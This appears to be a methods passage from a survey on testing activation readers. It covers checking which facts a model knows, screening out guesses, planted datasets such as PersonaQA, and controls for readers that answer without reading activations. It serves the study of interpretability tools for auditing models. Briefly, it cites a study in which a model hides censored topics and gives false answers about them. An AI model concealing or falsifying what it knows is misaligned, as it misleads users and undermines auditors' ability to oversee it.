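Drawing more samples from the same prompt does little to rule out lucky guesses, because a model can repeat the same guess every time. Changing the details that the guess depends on helps more. For example, asking whether Charlotte Brontë wrote *Middlemarch*, then whether Elizabeth Gaskell did, then whether Thomas Hardy did, forces a model that doesn't know the answer to make several separate guesses. Open-ended questions also help, because a single guess is unlikely to be right. A model that picks at random from 200 novelists and repeats its choice ten times passes only 0.5 percent of the time.

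### Known, absent and undetermined

Gekhman and colleagues sorted their questions into four categories by how consistently the model answered. They call the scheme SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. The last column below gives the model's accuracy on test questions in each category after they fine-tuned it on other facts from the same collection.

| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions | Later accuracy |
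|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer correct with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer correct with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, a sampled answer correct at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | No correct answer of either kind | Where is Benedict located? | 36% | 1.8% |

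The steep fall in the last column suggests that the sorting reflects something stable about the model rather than noise in one batch of answers.

Only the HighlyKnown category is close to what "known" should mean when grading readers. A question counts as WeaklyKnown if even one of its 160 sampled answers is right. A model with a 1 percent chance of answering correctly on each independent draw would get at least one right about 80 percent of the time, so a reader that doesn't report such a fact has hardly made a mistake. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used SliCK to study forgetting and kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions. A tester can also drop the middle categories.

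The Unknown category needs more caution. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model's greedy output as only a lower bound on what it encodes. They gave a model a question and up to ten related facts, after removing any that contained the answer, and trained it to write down the missing links. A separate, frozen model then answered the question using those links. A language model judged that more than half of the links contained knowledge that direct prompting had failed to draw out. It may have counted too many links, and training with rewards for correct answers may have taught the first model some of the facts. Even so, repeated wrong answers are weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

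A sensible rule is therefore to call a fact known if the model passes the threshold across wordings and in more than one format, and absent only if there is a separate reason to think the model never learned it. The tester treats every other fact as undetermined and leaves it out of the score, including natural facts that the model always gets wrong.

Keeping only the HighlyKnown questions would have discarded 76 percent of the collection that Gekhman and colleagues used. The remaining facts are those the model produces most dependably, and they may also be the easiest for a reader to find. A threshold this strict makes each reported miss more credible, but it probably also makes the reader's overall recall look better than it would be on facts the model knows less reliably. Publishing the number of undetermined items lets others judge how selective the test was.

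### Keeping verification apart from reading

The tester should use different prompts to verify what the model knows and to collect activations for the reader. A multiple-choice question about who wrote *Middlemarch* contains the right answer, and so does "Did George Eliot write *Middlemarch*?", so a reader could recover Eliot's name from the activations on either prompt by text inversion. The tester should also run each verification question in a fresh conversation, so that an earlier answer isn't in the context when they save the activations.

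In their experiments on invented people, Li and colleagues checked what the model knew by having it complete sentences such as "x is from", where x is a person's name. They took activations from a different sentence, "My name is x", which never appeared in training. That sentence gives only the person's name, so an activation reader can't copy the answer from it.

But "My name is x" doesn't require the person's favorite sport either, so the model may not retrieve it. If a reader then fails to report the sport, the activations it was given may not have contained it. An open question in a wording the tester held back from verification, such as "Who is the author of *Middlemarch*?", prompts the model to retrieve the answer without putting it in the text. The tester can save the activations before the answer begins and then let the model finish. If the model answers wrongly on that run, the tester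 should exclude the item from the score, however well the model did during verification.

The choice between the two prompts depends on what the tester wants to learn. A bare name tests whether a reader can find knowledge that nobody has asked the model for, which is closer to an auditor's problem. A question gives the reader a fairer chance and makes a miss easier to interpret.

### Facts the model cannot have

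A matched set of facts the model cannot know helps the tester identify an activation reader's false claims. Events from after the model's training data ends are a natural choice and easy to collect, but a model can often predict them, as when a sitting president wins again. Invented people and books are safer. If the tester is adding knowledge through training, the cleanest choice is to invent 200 people in one batch, train the model on 100 of them, and leave out the other 100.

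The impossible facts should resemble the known ones in everything except whether the model learned them. If the known set consists of famous novels and the impossible set of strange invented titles, a reader can tell them apart by how familiar the title is, without detecting whether the model knows who wrote each book. Both sets should take their names from the same source, use the same relations, and draw their answers from the same pool in the same proportions. An untrained copy of the target model is also a good comparison, because the tester can run exactly the same prompts through it.

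The impossible facts also solve the problem of correlated trials. Since the tester assigned their answers at random, the model can pass only by luck, and its pass rate measures how often that happens. With 500 impossible yes/no items and ten trials each, about five items would pass the nine-out-of-ten threshold if the guesses were independent. If 60 pass, the rate of lucky passes is 12 percent, and the tester needs a higher threshold or a harder format. This estimate requires no assumption about ρ. It may still be too low for real facts, because questions about them often contain hints that invented questions lack.

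### Natural facts and planted ones

Natural facts, which a model learned in its ordinary training, are more realistic, and the tester can use the target model as it is. But nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in the training data or in what form. It is also hard to establish that the model doesn't know a fact, as the Unknown category shows. And a reader that began as a copy of the target model learned the same facts from the same data.

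With invented facts planted through training, the tester has a complete list of the facts, knows how many texts mentioned each one, and has a copy of the model from before the training. But invented facts may not behave like real ones, so Gekhman and colleagues, who considered using them, decided against it.

PersonaQA, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for testing activation readers, is the main example of planting. It describes 72 invented people, each with six attributes: country of origin and favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The experimenters had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all, and trained target models to predict the next token of these texts. They made three versions:

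- In the correlated version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names stay the same but the experimenters deal the attributes out again, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

Each version removes one way to guess. Shuffling breaks the link between a name and a culture, but a reader that answers "soccer" for every person will still sometimes be right. Invented words such as "Zephyrball" can't be guessed by chance, but the reader has to spell out a term that may be entirely new to it. If it fails, it may have detected the fact but lacked the vocabulary to express it. Karvonen and colleagues chose the shuffled version for their own tests partly because it uses only words that models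 already know.

To check that the training had worked, Li and colleagues gave the fantasy prompts to the trained Llama model and to an untrained one. They measured the share of answer tokens each model got right.

| | Country | Food | Drink | Music genre | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained model | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

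The row of zeros matters as much as the row beneath it because it rules out guessing as an explanation for the trained model's answers. Few checks on natural facts can do this. The readers in the study also scored zero on the fantasy version, and without this check, the model itself might have been the cause of their failure.

The trained model's scores are averages, so they don't establish that it knows any particular fact. Their mean is about 0.70. If the share of correct tokens is close to the share of correct facts, the model did not learn roughly 130 of the 432 facts, and a reader that reported nothing about those would be right. In a larger fantasy dataset that Li and colleagues made for a later experiment, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, the model scored 0.97 on sports but only 0.20 on countries, where random guessing among ten countries would score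 0.10. Checking each fact separately and keeping only those the model knew would have removed most of the country facts from the test.

Karvonen and colleagues had to rebuild PersonaQA because the original was not public. Their version has 100 people with shuffled attributes and 500 texts about each person. Each shuffled attribute came from someone else, but its value could still match the old one. In the example they print, Ahmed Hassan likes Arabic pop both before and after the shuffle, presumably because someone else liked it too. A tester should find and drop such cases, because guessing from a stereotype would still give the right answer.

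Planting invented facts can also damage the model's knowledge of the natural facts that a tester hoped to use alongside them. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on an equal mix of facts it knew and facts it didn't. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93 percent early in training, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained it only on facts it knew, its accuracy didn't fall this way.

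How much the model forgot depended heavily on the kind of name in the new facts. Facts about invented names that resemble real ones, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, caused forgetting that grew quickly with the number of facts. Facts about random identifiers caused almost none, even when there were a million. PersonaQA's people have realistic or at least pronounceable names, so they resemble the kind that caused forgetting, although Li and colleagues taught the model about them through biographies rather than question-and-answer pairs. A tester who mixes planted and natural facts should verify the natural ones on the fine-tuned copy, because results from the original model may be out of date.

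### The same facts in two formats

Karvonen and colleagues tested their PersonaQA models with two kinds of question before grading any reader. The models answered open-ended questions, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", correctly more than 80 percent of the time. They answered yes/no questions about the same facts, such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", correctly about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

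On yes/no questions, a model that used 80 percent of the facts and guessed at the rest would score 90 percent, while one that used only 10 percent and guessed at the rest would score 55 percent. The drop is therefore large enough that one tester could conclude that these models know most of what they were taught, and another that they know almost none of it, only because they used different question formats.

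Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may not be robustly present in the activations, which would partly explain their oracle's modest scores. But they also found that for the Llama and Qwen models, the oracle answered the yes/no questions better than the target models did. The oracle had never been trained on these people, so at least some of the information must have been in the activations, and the target models must have had trouble using it to answer yes/no questions. The oracle had an advantage because its training included yes/no classification, whereas the target models had learned about these people from biographies and interviews.

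Suppose the oracle reports that Maria Silva's favorite sport is hockey. The target model answers "hockey" when asked an open-ended question about her favorite sport, but "no" when asked whether it is hockey. A tester who had checked the model's knowledge only with yes/no questions would mark the oracle wrong, even though its report matches the model's open-ended answer.

Open-ended questions are better than yes/no questions for establishing that a model knows a fact, because correct answers are harder to guess, even over repeated attempts. If the model later fails yes/no questions about that fact, the fact should still count as known, but the knowledge is brittle. The tester can split the known facts into those the model gets right in both formats and those it gets right only when the question is open-ended, then report the reader's recall on each group. If recall is much lower on the brittle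 facts, the reader may not be the main problem. If recall is equally low on both groups, brittleness is a poor explanation. The format of the oracle's questions matters too, because comparing its yes/no answers with the model's open-ended ones mixes a difference in format with a difference in knowledge.

### How the training method affects readability

How an experimenter plants a fact may affect how easy it is to read, even if the fact passes every behavioral test. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: a belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context. They instilled each quirk by several methods, including training on example conversations, on documents that describe the quirk, and on pairs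 of answers where the model learns to prefer one. For the last method, they also tried building the quirk into the answer pairs from the model's original training, which is closer to how a model might acquire a quirk by accident.

They then adjusted the training so that models with a given quirk showed it at nearly the same rate, mostly within six percentage points. A behavioral test could hardly distinguish these models, but the accuracy of activation oracles on them varied widely with the training method. Models that had acquired the quirk through the original training data were among the hardest to read.

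Copying a quirk from one model to another had an even larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the outputs of the quirky ones, again matching how often the quirk appeared. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 percent in the copies. When the original had learned from pairs of answers, accuracy on the copies was 5.6 percent. One explanation they offer is that artificial training data has an unnatural style that leaves a readable trace, and the copies never see this data.

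Szablewski and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the precaution of diluting the training data with ordinary chat, as in the Taboo models. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder for oracles to identify in two of their eight comparisons and clearly easier in two. It made little difference in the other four.

The experiment differs from a test of factual recall. The models have only about a billion parameters, two of the three quirks are habits rather than facts, and the oracles mostly read the difference between a quirky model's activations and those of a reference model. When the oracles read the quirky models' activations directly, accuracy on the Italian food quirk was roughly the same for every training method. So the figures may not apply to an oracle that reads a single activation and answers a question about Maria Silva. But they do show that two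 models matched on behavior aren't necessarily equally readable.

A reader's recall on planted facts therefore depends partly on how the experimenter planted them. Testers can reduce this problem by teaching the same facts in at least two ways, confirming that the resulting models answer equally well, and reporting recall separately for each. They should also run the reader on a set of natural facts. If it finds 60 percent of the planted facts and 20 percent of the natural ones, 20 percent is the better estimate of its recall on a model that nobody has fine-tuned for the test.

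## Correct answers that do not show the model represents the fact

Repeated questioning can show that a model reliably gives the right answer, but not where the answer comes from. A model that relies on a clue in the question will be right whenever the clue suggests the correct answer.

### Guessing from names and base rates

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT, an early language model, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. That answer is less impressive given that BERT also gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, two more French-speaking actors.

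PersonaQA lets us measure this kind of guessing more precisely, because its people are invented. As a baseline for their activation readers, Li and colleagues put the questions to a Llama model that had never seen the biographies. Each prompt was "My name is x", with the person's name in place of x, followed by a phrase to complete, such as "The country of origin for x". The table shows how often the model's reply contained the listed answer.

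| Version of PersonaQA | Country | Food | Drink | Music genre | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 36% | 13% | 0% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows use the same names and questions and differ only in the answer key, so nearly all of the 36 percent on countries must come from the association between names and countries. The true rate of guessable answers is probably higher, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and the untaught model tended to write long replies.

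Suppose a target model has learned half of the countries and guesses the other half as accurately as the untaught model. It answers 68 percent of the questions correctly on the version where attributes fit the name, and about a quarter of those correct answers are guesses. It answers 51 percent correctly on the shuffled version, where only about one correct answer in 50 is a guess.

A model can also ignore the name and answer with whatever usually follows the question's wording. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often occurs with "was born in". This model will be right about everyone who was born in London. A tester can detect the problem by putting several invented names into the same sentence. If the model keeps answering "London", the answer comes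 from the wording.

Asking the question in more ways doesn't expose either habit. Saynova and colleagues put names from a name generator into sets of paraphrased sentences and kept a prediction if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. They collected 8,352 of these consistent predictions from GPT-2 XL and 9,224 from Llama 2 13B. The people named didn't exist, so none of the predictions could rest on knowledge of them.

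### Short lists and fixed preferences

When a question has few plausible answers, a model will often get it right by luck, especially with several attempts. Li and colleagues found this when they tested Patchscopes on the shuffled version of PersonaQA. They patched each activation into every layer of the reading model, which gave one output per layer, and counted the item as correct if any output contained the answer. Patchscopes scored 24 percent on favorite sports and 27 percent on board games, which looked like evidence that it was reading information from the activations.

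They then asked a Llama model the same questions without giving it any activations, as many times as there had been layers, with a different random seed each time. Under the same rule, it scored 19 percent on both. On food and drink, where lucky guesses are presumably less likely, neither method scored above 1 percent. Accepting any fact that the target model gets right at least once would be the same mistake, so the threshold has to be a high share of correct answers.

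Making "no" the right answer to half of the questions in a set lowers the average score of a model that always says "yes", but the model can still answer every question about a particular fact correctly. If every question about *Middlemarch* asks whether George Eliot wrote it, the model gets them all right whether or not it represents that fact.

Each fact therefore needs false versions of its own, such as whether Thomas Hardy wrote *Middlemarch*. If a model says "yes" with probability y regardless of the question, the chance that it accepts the true version and rejects all of k false ones is

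P(pass) = y(1 − y)ᵏ

A stricter test asks the model about both the true version of a fact and false versions of it, and requires every answer to be correct. A model that guesses "yes" at a fixed rate, independently on each question, passes at most 25 percent of the time with one false version and at most about 11 percent with three. A model that always says "yes" never passes. In multiple-choice questions, varying the position of the right option similarly catches a model that always picks the same position.

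### Answers supplied by the prompt

Sometimes the question contains its own answer. Poerner and colleagues searched LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, for cases where the subject's name included the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This was true of 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. When they deleted these questions, the accuracy of the smaller version of BERT fell from 29.2 to 22.3 percent.

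A program can find an answer that appears word for word in the prompt, but not one that the prompt only implies. A language model checked the missing links from the experiment by Ying and colleagues and classified over 80 percent as not derivable from the supporting facts. The rest, less than a fifth, may have come from the prompt, even though none of the supporting facts contained the answer.

For a question without supporting facts, the tester can delete the subject and check whether the model still gives the same answer. For example, if the title is removed from "Who wrote *Middlemarch*, the Victorian study of provincial life?" and the model still answers "George Eliot", the description was enough to produce the answer, so the original question doesn't test whether the model connects Eliot with that title.

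### Shortcuts in two-step questions

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without finding the intermediate answer, called the bridge entity. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year LeBron James was born. The intended route is to find the year, 1984, and then the host. But a model could correctly answer "the United States" just because James is a famous American athlete. Prince Harry is a better subject for the test, because he was born in the same year and a model that relies on association would wrongly answer "the United Kingdom".

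In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the intermediate step inside models. In one prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They first checked whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" strengthened the model's internal recall of Wonder, compared with a description of somebody else. They then checked whether stronger recall made the model use its information about his mother.

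For some types of relation, more than 80 percent of prompts showed signs of both steps. Across all types, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second, and larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. A model thus uses both facts to reach only some of its correct answers to two-step questions, and the answers alone don't show which ones.

Invented facts remove the shortcut, because nothing in a model's earlier training connects them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, were fine-tuned on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was natural. Models' success on natural two-step questions may therefore depend partly on associations that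 the invented pairs lack.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) shows that a model can rely almost entirely on a shortcut to answer questions correctly. The experimenters trained models that reason in vectors rather than words before answering, using multi-step questions from HotpotQA. For some of the models, they added a cue to the accompanying training text that favored the correct answer. These models scored close to 100 percent when the cue favored the correct answer, 13 percent when there was no cue, and almost zero when it favored a wrong answer. Models trained without the cue scored slightly above 60 percent whichever answer it favored.

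Cues in ordinary training data are rarely this reliable, so these figures are an extreme case. But a tester can use the same design to check any suspected shortcut, by moving the cue and seeing whether the answers change with it.

### Answers that arrive after the tap

The activations at the end of a question hold only what the model has computed by then. If the model then writes out its reasoning or calls a search engine, its correct answer may depend on those later steps.

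Ying and colleagues report Qwen3-8B's accuracy with and without written reasoning, given the same supporting facts in both conditions. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, it was right 14.4 percent of the time when it answered directly and 40.8 percent when it reasoned first. So at least about 65 percent of the correct answers it reached by reasoning were ones it didn't give when answering directly. The gain was smaller on TriviaQA, where one fact is usually enough and accuracy rose from 50.9 to 60.1 percent. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell slightly.

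Correct answers should be interpreted differently depending on whether the model used search or reasoning. If the model looked the answer up, it may never have known the fact. If it reasoned its way to the answer, it may have known all the facts it used but not yet retrieved them at the point where the activation was read. In both cases, a reader that reports nothing is right about the activation.

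The tester verifies each fact in the same mode used to save the activations, with tools and written reasoning turned off and only a few tokens allowed for the answer. This excludes facts that the model can reach only through written reasoning. Saving the activations at the end of the reasoning would bring those facts back, but by then the answer is usually in the text, so a reader could get it by text inversion.

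### What guesses look like inside the model

Researchers have relied for years on data that includes correct but misleading answers. A well-known study of how models recall facts used 1,209 statements from a set called CounterFact, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found 510 that the model probably completed using surface clues such as names, and 365 about subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorized the fact.

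They then compared recalled facts with guesses by causal tracing. This method corrupts the subject's name inside the model, which lowers the probability of the answer, and then restores one internal state at a time to see how much of the probability returns. For recalled facts, the recovery peaked at the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. Guesses based on names or wording showed no such peak. When they blocked the model's last position from attending to the subject, the answer's probability fell by about 80 percent for recalled facts but didn't fall for those guesses.

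Whether the model recalls a fact or guesses it affects where to take activations. The last token of the subject's name is a good choice for a recalled fact, because models reportedly retrieve facts there. But if the model is guessing, there may be nothing at that position for the reader to find, even though the model answers correctly every time.

Averaging results over many answers can hide that some were guesses. Saynova and colleagues mixed recalled facts, guesses based on names or wording, and inconsistent guesses in roughly equal parts, and the averaged result still showed the peak typical of recall. They also trained a small network to sort individual cases into these three kinds and a fourth, ordinary text that states no fact. It was right 72 to 78 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. That is accurate enough to flag suspicious items for a closer look, but not to determine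 whether the model represents a fact.

### Screening the verified facts

Four tests can remove most of these cases from a set that has already passed the threshold. Each has a drawback, and three can also remove many facts that the model knows.

The tester should start with shuffled or counterfactual versions. For planted facts, shuffling the attributes as in PersonaQA requires a training run but loses almost no true knowledge.

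Testers can't reassign natural facts at random, so they must either find facts where the clue and the truth disagree, such as Ceccaldi's native language, or delete those where they agree. Poerner and colleagues deleted them. For Jean Marais, they had BERT complete the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language", then repeated this with "Marais". If French was among the top three answers to either sentence, they deleted the question.

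This filter removed 58 percent of the questions about native languages and 56 percent of those about nationality. Many people with French names do speak French, and a model may know this about Marais in particular, so the filter also discards many facts that a model has learned. Even so, it seems to have removed questions that BERT was answering from the name. Across both filters, BERT lost nine points, while a version that received a vector for the person or thing instead of the name lost less than one. If the deleted questions had just been about better-known subjects, both versions' scores should have dropped.

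Saynova and colleagues used a stricter filter that also required evidence that the model had memorized the fact, and they used the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page as that evidence. Only 191 separate facts passed for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B. This suited their aim, which was to collect clean examples rather than count everything the models knew, but a tester who copies the method will lose any obscure fact the model has learned. Some guesses still passed the filter, including ones based on the names of things other than people.

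The next test is to reverse the question. After asking who wrote *Middlemarch*, the tester asks which novels George Eliot wrote and checks that the list includes *Middlemarch* but not *Cranford*. This takes one extra question per fact. It catches guesses from names fairly well, because a model that guessed "French" from the name Jean Marais couldn't work back from "French" to the name. But the test works only when the answer fits a small number of subjects, and many people speak French. A model that only loosely associates "Eliot" with "Middlemarch" would also pass, because the association works in both directions.

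Reversal is the test most likely to reject a fact the model knows. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so texts that mention a novel before its author train it to predict the author from the title, but it may never learn to predict the title from the author. A model trained on biographies that begin with a person's name might know that Gravos Brixuna likes Zephyrball but be unable to name anyone who likes Zephyrball. So when a model fails the reversed question, it makes more sense to mark the fact as known in one direction, and question the reader in that direction too, than to drop the fact.

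A more demanding test uses the fact as an intermediate step. For instance, the tester could ask for the county where the author of *Middlemarch* was born. The answer is Warwickshire, though a model might also guess it from the novel's setting in the English Midlands. Planted facts work better. If the shuffled data make Mohammad Aziz a Frenchman, the tester can ask for the capital of the country he comes from. "Paris" is hard to explain unless the model has the planted fact, because a model guessing from his name would be more likely to say Islamabad. The question also joins an invented fact to a natural one, the combination that models could manage in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. However, the tester has to verify the added fact separately.

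A correct answer to such a question is strong evidence that the model represents the fact, but a wrong answer is very little evidence that it doesn't. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models a prompt of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about a birth year that required following one of those links. The models had 8 billion parameters and had trained on a trillion tokens. Guessing is right a third of the time, and most of the models did no better. Standard transformers reached about 50 percent, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The prompt contained all the necessary facts, so the models can't have failed because they lacked them.

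Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that the failures can be systematic. They trained a small transformer from scratch on invented symbols. The training data included every individual fact and two-step questions built from some of them. The model answered new two-step questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in the two-step training questions, and later improved on those where only the second fact had. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model stayed near chance throughout training, although it could state that fact when asked directly.

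The model failed these questions because of how the work was split between its layers. The lower layers found the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had been trained only to turn a finished answer into output for those facts, not to take a further step. Zhang and colleagues then trained the upper layers on the same single facts, presented as internal vectors, without using any more two-step questions. The model improved substantially on the questions it had been failing, which supports their conclusion that it already had the knowledge it needed.

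The bridge entity can therefore be present in the activations even when the model's final answer is wrong. A tester who drops every fact that fails the two-step test may discard some that the reader could have reported correctly. It is better to treat a pass as extra evidence that the model represents the fact and to ignore a failure.

The last test compares the target model with one known to lack the fact. For planted facts, the tester can use the copy of the target from before it was trained on them. For natural facts, the nearest substitute is an older model whose training data ends before the event, but it will differ from the target in other ways too. The tester also has to decide what to do with the items that the comparison model gets right. Dropping them all would remove 36 percent of the countries from the version of PersonaQA where attributes fit the name, and the target may well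 have learned many of those from the biographies.

A low score from a model that was not trained on the facts also does not guarantee that they are hard to guess. Li and colleagues repeated the baseline with Ministral, another small model. Without training on the biographies, it named the right country only 3 percent of the time. Yet a trained reader built from Ministral scored 100 percent on the same countries, and 1 percent once the attributes were shuffled, so the countries must have been guessable from the names. The baseline was low because Ministral mostly refused to answer or produced chat until it reached the 20-token limit. A fair comparison needs to include a few examples of the expected format in the prompt, or check which candidate answer the model assigns the highest probability.

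### How much consistency counts as knowing

Most philosophers who write about knowledge agree that a guess is not knowledge, as Saynova and colleagues note. The dispute is about whether a model knows a fact that it recalls when asked directly but can't state in reverse or use to work out something else.

On the strict view, a model like this has memorized a response. Someone who answers "George Eliot" when asked "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", but can't apply anything they know about Eliot to the novel's author, hasn't quite grasped who wrote it. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives this view some support. They took the vector for an entity from one fact and put it into a question that reached the same entity by another route. Early in training, when the model had mostly memorized its data, the swap usually made its answer wrong. Later the model answered correctly after the swap, and around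 the same time it began to answer two-step questions it had not seen before. So storing an entity separately in each context seems to be different from having one representation that works in all of them.

The lenient view is that direct recall is enough to count as knowledge. We say that people know the words of a song even if they can't start from the middle. For some purposes, a single successful wording is all that matters. A model that reveals a private telephone number in reply to one question has revealed it, however badly it does on other questions. And if a model struggles with two-step questions even when the facts are in front of it, someone who takes the strict view will mistake a general weakness in reasoning for ignorance of thousands of separate facts.

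The lenient view is more defensible for grading readers, at least when the claim being tested is only that the model has a fact. If the claim is that the model can use the fact in planning or inference, the strict tests are the relevant ones.

Choosing which correct answers to count can greatly change a reader's recall. Suppose a target model answers 1,000 questions correctly. It recalls 400 of the facts on every test, recalls another 350 only when asked directly, and guesses the remaining 250 from clues. If the reader reports 320 of the first group and 140 of the second, its recall is 80% when only the first group counts and about 61% when both groups count.

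| Facts that count as known | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that pass every test (strict) | 400 | 80% |
| All those the model recalls (lenient) | 750 | 61% |
| All correct answers, and the reader never guesses | 1,000 | 46% |
| All correct answers, and the reader guesses 200 of the 250 from the same clues | 1,000 | 66% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that bad screening can raise or lower a reader's recall. A reader is marked down if it correctly reports nothing about the guessed items. If it has learned the same associations as the target model, it gets credit for reproducing the model's guesses, which in this example raises its recall above its score on the facts the model actually recalls.

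The strict and lenient figures describe the same reader, so a tester should publish both, along with the reader's recall on the 350 facts that only direct questions elicit. Here that recall is 40 percent. The tester should also choose a definition of knowledge before running the reader. Otherwise, they could easily choose, without meaning to, the one that gives the score they hoped for.

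## Controls for readers that answer without reading the activation

Even after a tester has settled which facts the target model knows, a reader can report one of them correctly without reading it from the activation. An oracle began as a language model, so it can name the author of *Middlemarch* from its own memory once it has the title, whether the title came from the tester's question or from text inversion.

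Leaving the title out of the question therefore helps only a little. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) gives a reason to expect text inversion from oracles: most of their training consists of predicting the tokens near an activation.

The reader can also take its answer from the question. Li and colleagues took activations from a text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin and gave them to a reader trained by the LatentQA method. The reader agreed when the question stated that the official currency must be the shekel, but when the question only tentatively suggested the forint, the reader corrected it to the New Zealand dollar.

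According to Denamganaï, a monitor that sees both the transcript and the activations can outperform one that sees only the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript leaves open. The text of a question about *Middlemarch* doesn't establish whether the model knows the author, but anyone would guess that a large model does, so an activation reader has little room to improve on that guess.

The table lists six controls, each aimed at a different way of answering without reading the fact from the activation.

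| Control | What the tester does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | Asks the reader the same question with nothing inserted | The reader answered from the question and its own memory |
| Activation from another prompt | Inserts an activation from an unrelated text | The reader gives this answer whatever activation it receives |
| Text-only model | Gives a model the prompt but no activation | Anyone who saw the prompt could have answered |
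| Identical tokens, different contexts | Takes activations from the same words after different earlier text | The reader answered from the words at the tap |
| Reader that knows less | Plants facts in the target that the reader never learned | The reader supplied the fact from memory |
| Reader that knows more | Plants facts in the reader that the target never learned | The reader attributes its own knowledge to the target |

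### Removing or replacing the activation

The oracles built by Karvonen and colleagues add a rescaled activation to the vector at each placeholder, so a tester can run one without an activation by skipping that addition. Inserting a vector of zeros instead won't work, because the rescaling formula divides by the inserted vector's length. If the oracle still names Eliot, its earlier answer was not evidence that it had read the activation.

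Leaving the placeholder empty can mislead because an oracle is never trained on empty placeholders. It may behave oddly, and a refusal would make the original answer look better than it was. Inserting an activation from another prompt, such as a recipe, avoids this problem because it is the kind of input the oracle was trained on. If the oracle still answers that the model is thinking of George Eliot when given the recipe activation, it is answering from the question.

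Neither control rules out text inversion. Replacing the *Middlemarch* activation with one from a recipe removes the title along with everything else, so an oracle that recovered only the title would change its answer too.

A test on censored topics shows why the no-activation run matters. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested an oracle on Qwen3, a Chinese model that has learned about these topics but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The experimenters prompted Qwen3 about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square, the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners and the detention camps in Xinjiang. They then gave its activations to the oracle and asked what the model was hiding.

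The oracle distinguished the sensitive topics from banal ones every time. But an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well, and gave more detail about Falun Gong and Xinjiang. The oracle also revealed censored information more readily when it received no activations. Its answers about Falun Gong and Tiananmen were sometimes better without activations.

The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it learned about these events from the same training data as the target. Its fine-tuning on many kinds of questions apparently also made it less likely to censor information about them. If the original Qwen3 refuses a question and the oracle answers it, the oracle may therefore be using its own knowledge instead of the target's activations. The test used only three prompts, so it can't show how often this happens. To check for it, the comparison also has to include the oracle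 with the activations removed.

### Giving the prompt to a text-only model

Li and colleagues ran the text-only control on six kinds of fact that earlier studies had used to show that readers work. Each item was a short text that mentioned a subject, such as a country or an athlete. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed the text, and the reader had to complete a phrase such as "The official currency of x" from the activations. The text-only model was another copy of Llama that received the text and the phrase. An answer counted as correct if the right words appeared within the first 20 tokens.

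| Fact | Text-only model | LatentQA-style reader | Patchscopes | Model given reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
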